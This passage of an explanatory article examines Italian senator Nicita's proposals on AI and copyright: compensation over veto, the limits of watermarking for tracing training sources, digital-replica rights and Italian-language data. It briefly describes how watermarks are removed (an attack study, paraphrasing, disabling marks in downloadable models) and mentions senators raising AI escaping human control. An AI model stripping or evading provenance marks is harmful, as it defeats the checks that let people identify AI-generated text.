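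In law and economics, Nicita's field, this is a liability rule. The owner cannot refuse the use but has a right to compensation. Such rules make sense when bargaining is expensive, and no developer can negotiate separately with the owners of millions of texts. Many authors would still object to losing the right to refuse.

The sums could also be very small. If a service built on 100 million works set aside €1 million a year for their owners, an equal share would be one cent per work. Any sensible minimum payment would exclude nearly every owner, and the money would go to the few works whose contribution stood out, if that contribution could be measured.

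Nicita hopes that watermarking will make this possible. He told the Senate that research on it would let people know exactly when a system uses a piece of content, for what purpose, and who created it. He expects too much of the technique, because a watermark on an AI system's output identifies the system, not the sources. During training, each text slightly changes some of the billions of numbers that make up the model, but the model does not keep the text as a separate item that a watermark could track.

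In a partial exception, Sander, Fernandez, Durmus and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can retain a detectable statistical trace. This trace may help prove that a developer used a certain body of text, but it does not measure how much that text contributed to a particular answer.

Tracing is much more realistic when a chatbot searches the web and uses a page it has just opened, because the company can log the visit. For training, the amendment's detailed register of the works used would probably help authors more than the watermark.

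People can also deliberately remove watermarks. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked image watermarks without access to the detectors, after which the most resistant scheme was detectable in only 43% of cases. Paraphrasing or translating a text can weaken its watermark, and someone who runs a downloadable model can often switch the watermark off. The AI Act requires robust marks only as far as technically feasible.

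Marking by the large companies should still catch much careless use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

### The "digital self" and the Italian language

In the same speech Nicita called for a right over one's "digital self" (translated), particularly for actors and other artists whose identity can become an economic good. Another July amendment he co-signed would have required permission for any digital replica almost indistinguishable from a real person's face or voice. Heirs could have given or refused permission for 50 years after the person's death. Unauthorised use for profit would have carried a penalty of €500 to €1,500, plus damages.

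The amendment allowed replicas for satire, where existing law may protect people better. The satirical television programme *Striscia la Notizia* broadcast deepfakes of the journalist Enrico Mentana saying things he never said. After Mentana complained, Italy's data protection authority concluded that even satirical deepfakes must respect a person's dignity and the principles of data protection law, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

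Nicita said Italy risks losing a store of knowledge if every generative model starts from a foreign language, a danger that Japan and India had recently recognised. A model trained on little Italian text will contain less information about Italian law, literature and local history. Unlike most copyright campaigns, his concern for the language therefore favours more training on Italian text. If Italian publishers could all refuse to let models train on their archives, the models would have even less Italian text to learn from. His preference for payment over a veto suits this concern, provided the payments are large enough for publishers to accept.

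Neither of his two speeches on the AI law discusses risks from more advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control. Other senators raised the subject in September. Enrico Borghi of the centrist party Italia Viva recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google to study the technology's risks. Orfeo Mazzella of the Five Star Movement ended his speech by asking whether people or AI would dominate the world. Nicita, who spoke next, compared AI with the combustion engine, a great innovation that people may use only with a driving licence and under rules.
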